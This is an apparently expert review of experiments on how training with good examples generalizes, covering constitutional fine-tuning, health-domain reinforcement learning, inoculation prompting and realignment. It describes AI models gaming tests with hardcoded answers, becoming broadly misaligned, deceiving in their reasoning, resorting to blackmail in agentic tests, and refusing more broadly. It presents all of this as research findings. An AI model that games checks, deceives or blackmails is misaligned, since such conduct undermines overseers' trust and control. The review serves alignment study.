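The team produced good answers with constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites answers according to a written list of principles. One prompt was a request for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. The helpful-only model replied with more than 35 suggestions, starting with gossip and false accusations. Hermes 3, a much larger model with little safety training, then criticised and revised the reply over three rounds. The final version was a refusal with reasons and a suggestion for a better way to deal with the co-worker.

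The team repeated this process with four constitutions of ten articles each. In the consequentialist constitution, an action's outcomes determine whether it is right. The deontological constitution sets duties that hold whatever the outcome. The virtuous constitution draws on Aristotle's account of good character. The subordinate constitution adapts his account of the "natural slave" into rules for an assistant whose goals come from humans. All four led to a refusal in the co-worker example, but for different reasons.

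Each fine-tuning dataset had 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safety answers. The safety answers covered many kinds of harm in the broad datasets, but only harassment or only illegal acts in each narrow one. There were three datasets for each of four constitutions, which gave twelve fine-tuned models.

The team also kept one category of harm out of each narrow dataset. Two judge models checked 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and the team removed the two they flagged. The judges found no misinformation in 700 prompts about illegal acts. Other categories could still overlap. The illegal-acts data may well include requests about drugs or weapons, which would explain why three of the four models trained on it were safer on chemical and biological requests than their broadly trained counterparts.

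Each model answered each of 240 HarmBench requests five times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. The table gives the percentage judged harmful. The last two columns cover only the category the team kept out of training.

| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only | Chemical and biological requests, after harassment only | Misinformation requests, after illegal acts only |
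|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 90.7 |
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |

Even the weakest narrow model, trained on harassment under the subordinate constitution, gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model. Training on illegal acts alone achieved 93% to 95% of the reduction from broad training, and training on harassment alone achieved 74% to 87%. These effects are far too large to be noise. The models also improved a great deal on the held-out categories, although after harassment training they still gave harmful answers to roughly a third to almost half of the chemical and biological requests.

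The harassment examples helped most with similar requests. Under the virtuous constitution, the harassment-trained model gave harmful answers to 9.3% of misinformation requests but 37.3% of cybercrime requests. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that harmful behaviour spreads more easily to prompts close to the training data.

Del Pinal and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the constitutions changed with the training data. The virtuous constitution was safest after broad training, but the consequentialist one was safest after harassment training. On misinformation, the consequentialist, deontological and virtuous models were about equally safe after broad training, but the consequentialist model was clearly worse than the other two after training on illegal acts. They conclude that developers should choose an ethical framework partly by its "projectability", or how well its effects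 carry over to situations unlike the training data.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for particular rankings is weak. The harassment-trained consequentialist model did 3.5 points better than the virtuous one. This difference is about 2.1 standard errors if all 1,200 answers from each model are independent, as the team's significance test assumes, but less than one if the five answers to a prompt are no more informative than a single answer. Each condition also has only one training run, so a repeat could change the order. The evidence that the subordinate constitution ranks last is stronger, because it had the highest overall harm rate under all three kinds of training.

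### Whether the models learned only to refuse

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on HarmBench, so a good score doesn't show whether a model behaves better or has only learned to refuse. Refusal also spreads easily, as Zhao and colleagues found with models trained to refuse financial questions. The 500 helpful examples should have discouraged Del Pinal and colleagues' models from refusing too broadly, but the team did not test the models on ordinary requests for help.

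The HarmBench gains are increases in refusal. Domingues and colleagues distinguish a loss of refusal from emergent misalignment, so the gains don't show whether the narrow models would treat an unsuspecting user better.

Del Pinal and colleagues' persona test gives a partial answer. They showed each model 360 statements about ethics and asked whether it would say such things. The statements covered deontology, utilitarianism (the best-known form of consequentialism), virtue ethics and deference to authority. About half contradicted the view being tested, so a model could not score well by agreeing with everything. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models agreed with two of these views.

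| Model | Agreement with deontology | Agreement with utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63 | 61 |
| Deontological, harassment only | 96 | 35 |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 94 | 60 |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 32 | 84 |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 56 | 75 |

Learning only to refuse would not produce this pattern, because both constitutions taught the model to decline requests for harassment, yet they moved its stated ethical views in opposite directions. The narrow models in the table also took a clear position on most statements, so they were not refusing everything. The results for the other two constitutions are less informative. The starting model already agreed with virtue ethics 93% of the time, which left little room for that to increase, and the broad subordinate model often hedged.

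The team scored each constitution by taking the change on the constitution's own view and subtracting the average change on the other three. The deontological model trained on harassment gained 33 points on its own view and lost an average of 11.1 on the others, for a score of 44.1. The deontological constitution averaged 37.5 across the two narrow datasets and the consequentialist one averaged 33.9, but the other two each averaged under 4.

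Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that narrow training can bring out a specific ethical persona as well as a generic good assistant. A simpler explanation is that the models repeated views from their training data. The deontological answer about the co-worker includes the claims that rightness does not depend on good outcomes and that every person has inviolable rights. A model trained on hundreds of such answers would need to generalize very little to agree that duties hold regardless of consequences. The judge seems to have rewarded this language too. When the consequentialist model endorsed developing a virtuous character but justified it by the consequences, the judge marked the response as disagreeing with virtue ethics.

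The test therefore shows that the models learned something besides refusal, which rules out the simplest version of the objection. It does not show that they became more honest or considerate in ordinary conversations. A useful control would train models on the same prompts with plain refusals that give no ethical reasons. If harmful answers fell just as much, the ethical persona would not be needed to explain the safety gain.

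A model's stated views can also differ from what it internally represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares these internal representations after character fine-tuning and in emergent misalignment. Character fine-tuning could make a model speak fluently as a persona while changing the representations little, whereas emergent misalignment changed them well beyond the harmful training domain. Del Pinal and colleagues did not measure internal representations, so their training may have changed what their models represent as true about ethics or only what they say.

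Good behaviour can also spread to contexts where it does harm. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training answer was appropriate in its domain, but the models behaved the same way in contexts where it was wrong. The share of misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

### From bioethics to environmental policy

In 2025, students in a Harvard course on AI safety ran a small experiment using questions that have no obvious harmful request to refuse. They had GPT-4o write 50 bioethics questions, such as whether to fund expensive fertility treatment when basic prenatal care is underfunded. They expanded these to about 6,000 by varying details such as the patient's age or the treatment. GPT-4o then answered each question using the four principles of bioethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice).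 The students fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, on these answers and tested it on 50 questions about environmental policy.

GPT-4o rated the answers' alignment from 0 to 100, and the average score rose from 77.6 before fine-tuning to 82.4 after, closing about a fifth of the gap to 100. An earlier attempt with about 600 examples failed. The standard misalignment rate, which counts only answers scoring below 30, would probably not have shown the gain.

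It is less clear that the higher scores reflect better values. GPT-4o wrote the training answers and also graded the test, so the small model may have gained points by writing more like GPT-4o. Coherence also rose, from 81.8 to 84.9. The example the students discuss asks whether to enforce fishing quotas that would deprive communities of their livelihoods. The original model listed pros and cons, with one item on both lists, and never quite answered. It scored 75. The fine-tuned model scored 85 with a shorter answer that took a position, which is better mainly because it addresses the question.

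The difference in length could also have affected the results, because the bioethics experiment did not control for it. *An Emergent Mirage* found that the apparently rapid repair of misaligned models largely disappeared after controlling for response length. The students also calculated their confidence intervals by repeating GPT-4o's judgments, so the intervals reflect the judge's inconsistency but not the variation that would come from choosing another 50 questions.

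Another experiment by the same students makes a purely ethical explanation less likely. They trained the same small model on its own answers to 6,000 ordinary prompts, on topics like geometry and citing sources. Its alignment and coherence scores on Betley and colleagues' questions also rose, apparently because it followed prompts better. If ordinary text can raise the alignment score of a model this weak, the bioethics result needs a control in which GPT-4o answers equally varied questions on a topic unrelated to ethics.

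### Rewarding good behaviour in health conversations

The strongest evidence so far comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which compared two models trained by reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. One model received only OpenAI's standard training tasks. For the other, the researchers replaced 5% of those tasks with health conversations and rewarded beneficial behaviour in them.

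The health-trained model scored higher than the baseline model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and 14 of these improvements were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Its score fell significantly on one evaluation. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points. The table shows four of the evaluations, all scored so that higher is better. It also gives each gain as a share of the baseline model's headroom, which is the gap between its score and the maximum.

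| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-trained | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | 0.043 | 72% |
| Avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 31% |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | 0.068 | 17% |

The coding result is the most striking because conversations about symptoms and treatment have little in common with cheating on a programming task. The coding evaluation also had the most room for improvement. The gain on the general misalignment evaluation was not statistically significant.

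The team ran most of its checks on a related model. Special data made up 5% of this model's training data, covered twelve domains, from law to creative writing, and rewarded fifteen traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 independently constructed evaluations, by an average of 9.1 points. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly with these rewards, but none did when the team kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead. The benefit therefore came from what the training rewarded, not just from exposure to difficult conversations.

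Refusal accounts for part of the gain. The twelve-domain model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared answers only to prompts that neither model had refused, the twelve-domain model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

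That average overstates the wider benefit, because seven of the 20 evaluations measure traits that the team trained. Across the other 13, the average gain is about 0.06. The gain in avoiding cheating on coding tasks remains, at 0.218, but the evaluations of scheming and of deception in written reasoning show essentially no gain. Refusal therefore does not fully explain the gains, though it may explain most of the gain on some evaluations.

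A model might also behave better only because it recognises that it is being tested. This is less likely in the 16 of the 53 evaluations that used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The twelve-domain model did better on 14 of those 16, but the average gain on these evaluations was 3.6 points, well below the overall average. This is good evidence that some of the improvement reaches real users, though the team does not claim to have ruled out test recognition.

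The training was narrow in subject, because all the conversations were about health, but it rewarded beneficial traits that apply to almost any subject. A model that learns to be truthful about medicine and is then truthful about code has generalized across subjects but is still showing the same trait. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap in traits and regard it as part of their hypothesis that a few general tendencies underlie many kinds of good behaviour.

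The team's own data modestly supports that hypothesis. Across 13 OpenAI models, the average correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was 0.107. This is higher than chance would produce, but a model's score on one evaluation is usually a poor predictor of its score on another. After the team adjusted for general ability, the average fell to 0.063. Training may still improve many behaviours together, as it did here, even if models have no single quantity of goodness that rises or falls.

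### Comparing good and bad training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, which can be roughly compared with the good health training. The bad advice lowered the score on misalignment by 0.36 and the score on alignment questions by 0.46. The health-only training raised the same scores by 0.037 and 0.043. The raw changes from the bad advice were about ten times as large.

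Much of this difference may arise because the baseline already scored 0.840 and 0.940, which left the good training little room to improve it. If the harmed model started from similar scores, the bad advice removed 43% and 49% of its good performance, while the good training closed 23% and 72% of the baseline's remaining gap. These effects are of the same order of magnitude, though the 23% comes from the gain that was not significant. The methods also differ too much for a firm conclusion. The bad advice made up all of a separate fine-tuning run that started from a model without the reinforcement learning, while the good conversations made up 5% of a longer and more varied run.

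The same experiment suggests that good training can protect against later harmful fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned the twelve-domain model on the bad medical advice, its scores for misalignment and alignment questions fell by only 0.08 and 0.07. Because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, ordinary reinforcement learning might provide some or all of this protection.

A better yardstick would compare how much a behaviour changes outside the training domain with how much it changes inside. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this for two unwanted behaviours, unsafe advice and sycophancy. They fine-tuned five open models with many different settings and recorded how often the behaviour appeared in each domain. For each pair of domains, the results fell close to a line:

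Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in).

p_in is the rate of the behaviour in the training domain, and p_out is its rate in another domain. The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. Like log-odds, it stretches differences near 0% and 100%, which reduces the problem of unequal headroom. The slope β is the change outside the training domain per unit of change inside it.

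Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line relating how common a behaviour was in other domains to how common it was in the trained domain. Mukherjee and colleagues quote slopes from 0.16 to 0.82 for unsafe advice in individual models when all layers were trained. For sycophancy the slope was close to 1, so the behaviour was about as common in other domains as in the trained one. How far an unwanted behaviour spreads therefore depends on the behaviour.

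Del Pinal and colleagues did not test good behaviour, but their harm rates allow a rough calculation on the same scale. Under the deontological constitution, training on illegal acts reduced harmful answers about illegal acts from 93.2% to 9.8%, a change of 2.78 probit units. Harmful answers to misinformation requests, the held-out category, fell from 90.7% to 15.2%, a change of 2.35 units, or 0.84 times the change in the trained category. Across all eight narrow models, this ratio ranges from 0.63 to 1.05, with a median of 0.82.

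On this measure, the good training spread at least as far as most of the unsafe advice. The comparison is only suggestive, because each ratio comes from two points, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues fitted lines to many training runs, and the models and domains differ. The behaviours also differ. Most of the good examples teach a model to decline harmful requests, which resemble one another more than questions about medicine and home repairs do.

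Domingues and colleagues' good-answer controls remain the most closely matched evidence. The models in those controls changed little on average, but they probably already wrote similar answers before training. Del Pinal and colleagues instead started with a badly behaved model and had no harmful training for comparison. An experiment combining the two designs would train on matched good and bad answers, starting from a model near the middle of the scale.

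## Inoculation prompting and the role of context during training

The experiments so far changed the training answers, but researchers can also keep the answers the same and change the context in which the model learns them. Betley and colleagues did this in their educational control, where training on insecure code caused no misalignment on the standard questions if the user had asked for insecure code. Inoculation prompting turns that result into a general method. During training, the developer adds a prompt that asks for or explains the unwanted behaviour, then removes the prompt at test time.

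### One training example with and without the prompt

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first demonstrated the method on two harmless traits. They rewrote the correct solutions to short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. For a problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, the training answer ends "72 CLIPS EN TOTAL EN ABRIL Y MAYO". To teach a model the capitals but not the Spanish, a developer changes only the system prompt, the instruction that comes before the user's message.

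| Stage | System prompt | Answer to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | Correct, in Spanish capitals |
| Inoculated training | "You always speak in Spanish." | Exactly the same |
| Test | None, or a neutral one | Whatever the model now writes |

After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in all capital letters. After training with an inoculation prompt about Spanish, it almost never used Spanish but still often used capitals. An inoculation prompt about capital letters suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

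The team repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested the resulting models with a neutral prompt that asked for concise answers. The model inoculated against Spanish wrote capitalised English 75% of the time, and the one inoculated against capitals wrote ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. Neither combination appears in the training answers. The separation was less clean when the prompt didn't ask for concise answers, as capitalised English fell to 35%.

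### Preventing emergent misalignment

Tan and colleagues then applied the method to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One was the insecure code, another showed an assistant gaming the way its work was scored, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They placed the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." before every training example.

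This one sentence greatly reduced misalignment from all three datasets in GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The test was stricter than the original, with an alignment threshold of 50 instead of 30. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed, so the prompt had mostly prevented broader misalignment without preventing the narrow behaviour.

The wording of the prompt matters. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked. A nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors failed, and so did a meaningless string of characters. These controls make it unlikely that just any unfamiliar text would have worked.

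Tan and colleagues suggest that the model infers malicious intent from the training answers, and that the prompt provides another explanation for them. The result with odd tastes fits this suggestion, because those answers contain nothing harmful to copy. The suggestion also fits the view of Marks and colleagues that training examples are evidence about the assistant's character, because bad code written under orders to be evil is weak evidence of malice.

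One of the team's smaller experiments fits this account less well. They trained GPT-4.1 on number lists written by a copy of the model told to love owls, and the share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. A training prompt about hating owls prevented the increase, but one about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the prompt's meaning.

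### Cheating on coding tasks

Developers need such a method because they often can't check training answers perfectly. A common failure is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied this at the same time as Tan's team, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a small base model, on Python solutions that simply returned the expected output for one visible test.

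During training, researchers told the model to write code that passes only the provided test. With two of the four prompts tested, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, even though every training answer was a cheat. It could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those answers. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one forbidding C#, worked much less well.

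The method also helped in three other settings: agreement with users' wrong answers in maths, rude replies on Reddit, and a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. However, it could be sensitive to small changes in wording. In the maths setting, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the prompt far less effective.

The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic's late-2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al.). In it, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning became broadly misaligned. Changing the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable reduced the broad misalignment by 75–90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026).

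The model first learned ways to cheat from generated documents or prompts. During reinforcement learning, it then wrote its own cheating answers instead of imitating a fixed set, and what it learned from them still depended on whether the prompt allowed cheating. With reinforcement learning, however, a prompt that permits cheating can lead the model to cheat more often.

### Why the prompt changes what the model learns

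Tan and colleagues propose that if a prompt already produces the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to change its default behaviour. The one-step formula implies the same, because the weight on a bad training answer equals the model's current chance of giving a good one. For illustration, suppose an assistant normally answers well 95% of the time, but only 30% of the time after an instruction to be evil. The instruction lowers the weight from 0.95 to 0.30, so the same bad answer can produce a much smaller update.

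One experiment tested this by giving a prompt a new meaning. Qwen first learned to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob", and was then trained further on German answers. When the second round used the prompt "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. Without the first round, the model had not learned to associate Alice with German, and the same prompt did not keep German from spreading to other prompts. The effect was weaker in a similar experiment with capital letters.

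Wichers and colleagues turned the idea into an equation. Let T measure how strongly a model shows a trait:

change in default T = k · (T_answers − T_prompt).

T_answers is the level of the trait that the training answers push the model towards. T_prompt is the level the model shows under the training prompt before fine-tuning. The factor k is the share of the change that carries over from the training prompt to ordinary use. If the prompt alone raises the trait to the level of the answers, the bracket is zero and the default should not change.

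The equation predicts that prompts that elicit a trait more strongly inoculate against it better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 for code cheating in the larger model Mixtral, 0.57 for agreeing with wrong answers, 0.69 for rudeness and 0.90 for the misleading cue. But some of their prompts inoculated Qwen-2-7B against cheating even though none of them made the untrained model cheat, so reduced pressure can't be the whole explanation in that case.

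If every training example opens with the same unusual sentence, the model may also learn to behave in the new way only when that sentence is present. Removing the sentence would then suppress good and bad traits alike, which corresponds to a small k in the equation.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) provides evidence of this problem. It compares several methods on training data that combines a wanted and an unwanted trait. In the table, leakage measures how much of the unwanted trait remains, and the trigger rate measures how readily certain prompts bring it back.

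| Method | Leakage, Qwen / Gemma | Trigger rate (%), Qwen / Gemma | Wanted trait retained (%), Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 / 0.769 | 54.2 / 38.7 | 89.7 / 94.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 0.285 / 0.194 | 43.9 / 28.7 | 19.3 / 14.3 |
| Stratified inoculation prompting | 0.137 / 0.124 | 32.1 / 19.5 | 96.2 / 77.0 |
| Inoculation adapter | 0.321 / 0.220 | 8.4 / 44.3 | 2.5 / 6.0 |

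Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced the unwanted trait but also removed most of the wanted one. The figures imply a k of about 0.2 for both models, assuming that the prompt did not itself produce the wanted trait and that the untrained model rarely showed it.

The stratified version omits the inoculation prompt from a small set of clean examples that show only the wanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested this using the same requests and answers in both conditions. On average across six setups, giving 5% of the examples a standard helpful-assistant prompt improved retention of the wanted trait and reduced leakage. The benefit varied, and leakage increased in a setup about poetic style.

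### Unexpected triggers and inoculation adapters

If a model ties a trait to its training prompt, similar prompts may bring the trait back. *Conditional misalignment* reports this even for prompts with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that most strongly restored a suppressed behaviour also put the model into an internal state close to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording, though the evidence is correlational.

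A specially learned token doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every test prompt that contained the training token increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the training instruction often did too.

Riché and colleagues tried to avoid triggers by replacing the prompt with a low-rank adapter, a small removable correction to a model's weights. They first trained an inoculation adapter on answers that showed only the unwanted trait. With that adapter frozen and attached to the model, they trained a second one on the task data, then discarded the first and kept the second. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait during training, the second is pushed less toward learning it.

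In one setup, the task data were harmful recommendations about extreme sports, translated into French. The goal was for the model to learn to speak French without becoming emergently misaligned. The inoculation adapter was trained on 5,000 ordinary conversations that another model had rewritten to be blatantly misaligned. Adapters can also inoculate against traits that a prompt can't produce. For example, safety-trained models refuse to write hate speech when asked, so a prompt failed to inoculate against it, but an adapter succeeded.

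The team tested for triggers with prompts that should be harmless, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" and "You are a surprising, mysterious assistant." After inoculation prompting, such prompts brought the unwanted trait back. With the basic adapter, they revealed no new triggers in any of three setups. An automated search for harmful conversations also found none, which the team considers weak evidence that few or none exist.

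Across nine setups, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting did, but kept less of the wanted ones. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength kept more of the wanted traits but allowed some triggers. These averages have wide uncertainty. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports a comparison less favourable to the adapter, which kept almost none of the wanted trait. The adapter sharply reduced the trigger rate in Qwen, but in Gemma the rate was higher than with no inoculation.

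### Asking for good behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting limits how broadly harmful fine-tuning generalizes. Its success is not a case of emergent alignment, because a model that stays as well behaved as it was before training has not improved. But it does show that training on identical answers can generalize very differently depending on what the context implies about the assistant. This should hold for good answers too, since the equation does not require the trait to be bad, and the method also worked on neutral traits such as responding in Spanish and writing in capital letters.

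If so, a prompt that asks for good behaviour during training should reduce how much of that behaviour the model internalizes. The table applies the equation to a hypothetical good trait, measured from 0 to 100. The model starts at 20, the training answers push it towards 60, and k is 1.

| Training prompt | Level under that prompt before training | Predicted gain in the default | Default after training |
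|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Asks for the trait | 55 | 5 | 25 |
| Discourages the trait | 5 | 55 | 75 |

The closest test is in an appendix by Wichers and colleagues, who trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and empathetic, with a prompt asking for a playful response. The model learned neither trait as a default. Playful answers tend to be warm, so the prompt probably made the model more empathetic too, leaving little empathy to learn from the training. When the answers were playful and brief and the prompt asked only for brevity, the model did learn to be playful.

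The team also trained with a prompt asking for empathy. Across 32 combinations of training data, prompt and measured trait, the change under a neutral prompt was nearly as large as under the training prompt, so k was close to 1. This implies that if a request for empathy already produces empathetic answers, training on more of them will barely change the model's answers under a neutral prompt.

That is reasonable evidence that asking for a good trait can stop a model from adopting it. However, it comes from one model, which also graded the answers. The test questions were similar in kind to the training questions, so the experiment didn't measure generalization to a new domain. A direct test would train models on good answers in one domain under neutral, encouraging and discouraging prompts, then compare their behaviour in other domains without those prompts.

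Developers can also generate training answers with a prompt that encourages good behaviour, then remove the prompt before training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using prompts about honesty, transparency and deference to humans. The answers show better behaviour than the model's default, and the model has to learn that behaviour without the prompt. Their results don't show what would have happened if the prompts had been kept during training.

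### A ruthless prompt before aligned answers

Kutasov and colleagues also tried the reverse of inoculation. They trained on examples of an assistant behaving well in fictional scenarios where it could have reached its goal unethically, and they put a system prompt beginning "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals" before these aligned answers. The prompt makes misaligned behaviour more likely when a model follows it, but including it in training lowered the misalignment rate more than leaving it out. They mention this result in a single line and give no rate in the text, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

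The result is what the equation predicts for a discouraging prompt. In the one-step formula, a ruthless prompt makes a good answer less likely, which gives each good example more weight. Adding such a prompt may be an easy way to increase the effect of good examples on a model that already behaves well, without changing the answers.

The benefit depends on k. In the invented example, the discouraging prompt beats the neutral one only if k is above about 0.73. If k were as low as the comparison of methods suggests for ordinary inoculation prompting, most of the improvement would appear only with the ruthless prompt.

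Anthropic's result has other possible explanations. One is that good behavior despite a ruthless instruction is stronger evidence of good character than good behavior without temptation. Another is that the ruthless prompt may have made the training more like the test. Anthropic measured misalignment with agentic misalignment evaluations, fictional tests in which a model using tools can reach its goal by unethical means such as blackmail. Several of these give the model a strong goal, much as the ruthless prompt does. If this resemblance explains the result, the model may have learned to resist pressure from its instructions, which is useful but narrower than a general improvement.

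Wichers and colleagues ran a related experiment to check whether inoculation would harm a dataset that didn't need it. They put prompts asking for bad behaviour before clean answers and found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks. In the Reddit setting, however, where the prompts asked for mean replies and the answers were civil, the model became worse at following instructions in general. A ruthless prompt before aligned answers could have the same side effect, because each example trains the model to disobey its system prompt.

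## Realigning a misaligned model with small benign datasets

Inoculation prompting helps only if a developer expects the unwanted behaviour before training begins. A developer who discovers it afterwards can try to realign the model by fine-tuning it on benign data. Realignment also tests how broadly the effects of training on good examples generalize.

### Repairing GPT-4o with about 140 examples

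Wang and colleagues started with a copy of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned it on benign data, either secure code (the same domain as the harmful data) or correct health advice. Each repair took 35 training steps of four examples each, or about 140 examples.

The team asked 44 general questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on secure code, the rate fell from more than 10% to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. After training on health advice, it fell to 0.5%. Training on good medical examples had therefore reversed most of the broad misalignment caused by bad code, an effect Wang and colleagues call "emergent re-alignment".

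The repair was less complete on other measures. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain reverses the harmful training, while data from another domain mainly suppresses its spread. They add that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to repair.

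The harmful dataset had 6,000 examples, but a much smaller one might also have misaligned the model, so we cannot conclude from these numbers that good examples are forty times as powerful as bad ones.

The content of the repair data matters as well as its quantity. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, then compared short repairs that used the same number of examples, training steps and answer tokens. Corrected medical answers lowered the misalignment rate by 12.5 percentage points more than generic chat data did (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2). According to two of the three judge models, correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections of the original bad answers.

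### Whether repair restores old behaviour or teaches new behaviour

Each of these models was a well-behaved assistant before a single harmful fine-tuning run. That run may have changed how the model behaves without erasing what it learned in safety training. If so, a few good examples could restore the old behaviour, even if teaching it from scratch would take many more.

Askin and colleagues provide some support for this. They fine-tuned misaligned models on good answers from each of their twelve combinations of domain and task, then tested them on 240 prompts covering 29 topics. In most cases this brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. The spread of harmful behaviour had varied much more by task, so if repair spread in the same way, its success should also have varied by task. But some variation may be hidden, because a rate near zero can hardly fall further.

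The type of data that can repair a model supports the same conclusion. Epifano's survey of earlier work includes a successful repair with questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Most of these questions teach nothing about how to treat people, so the model is unlikely to have learned good values from them.

Refusals can recover after even less training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report that a single safety example, repeated for a few passes, fully restored safety in five models after harmful fine-tuning. They attribute this to the low-rank structure of the safety gradient, meaning that the weight changes that restore safety lie in only a few directions. In the one-step formula, the gradient of one safety example would then have a large inner product with the gradients of many others.

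*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models that had lost their refusals after harmless fine-tuning. Ten safety examples reversed the effect of 100 ordinary ones, and 50 reversed the effect of 5,000. Some refusals also returned without retraining when researchers made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct begin its answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The success rate of harmful requests fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of the model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The paper argues that the model must still have its knowledge of safety, because a fixed phrase contains none. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because "I'm sorry" makes a refusal the natural continuation even for a model with no safety training.

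Repair is sometimes harder than this. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that most realignment methods had limited effect on unsafe versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. One repair also reduced Llama's average usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8. How easily a model recovers seems to depend on the model, how the earlier training made it unsafe, and the repair method.

If repair mostly restores old behaviour, its speed is poor evidence that good examples can teach a new disposition. But restoration cannot explain every case of good behaviour spreading. The starting model that Del Pinal and colleagues used had no earlier safety training to restore, yet 500 safety examples made it much safer. A direct comparison would give the same good examples to two models that misbehave equally often, only one of which was previously aligned. The difference in how quickly they improve would measure how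 much of the repair is restoration.

### Answer length and repeated retraining

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues tested whether a repair lasts by retraining the same model several times. They took 6,000 questions from an existing dataset of risky financial advice and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three rounds, using answers in the order risky, safe, risky or safe, risky, safe. They used both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters. At intervals during training, they asked the model the eight standard questions 50 times each, and a judge model scored the answers with the usual thresholds.

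Misalignment rose sharply after training on risky answers and fell sharply within the first 40 safe examples, less than 1% of the safe dataset. The repaired model then stayed aligned through another full round of training on risky advice, so the brief repair seemed to have made it resistant to further harmful training.

The team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with safe answers of similar length to the risky ones, a realigned model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice.

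Rao and colleagues conclude that rapid realignment largely disappears after controlling for length. Their detailed results support a narrower conclusion, because the model still realigned soon after the data changed, but its resistance to the next round of harmful training clearly disappeared. The experiment is therefore better evidence against lasting realignment than against rapid realignment. Length also can't explain why corrections worked better than generic chat in Epifano's experiment, which matched the number of answer tokens.

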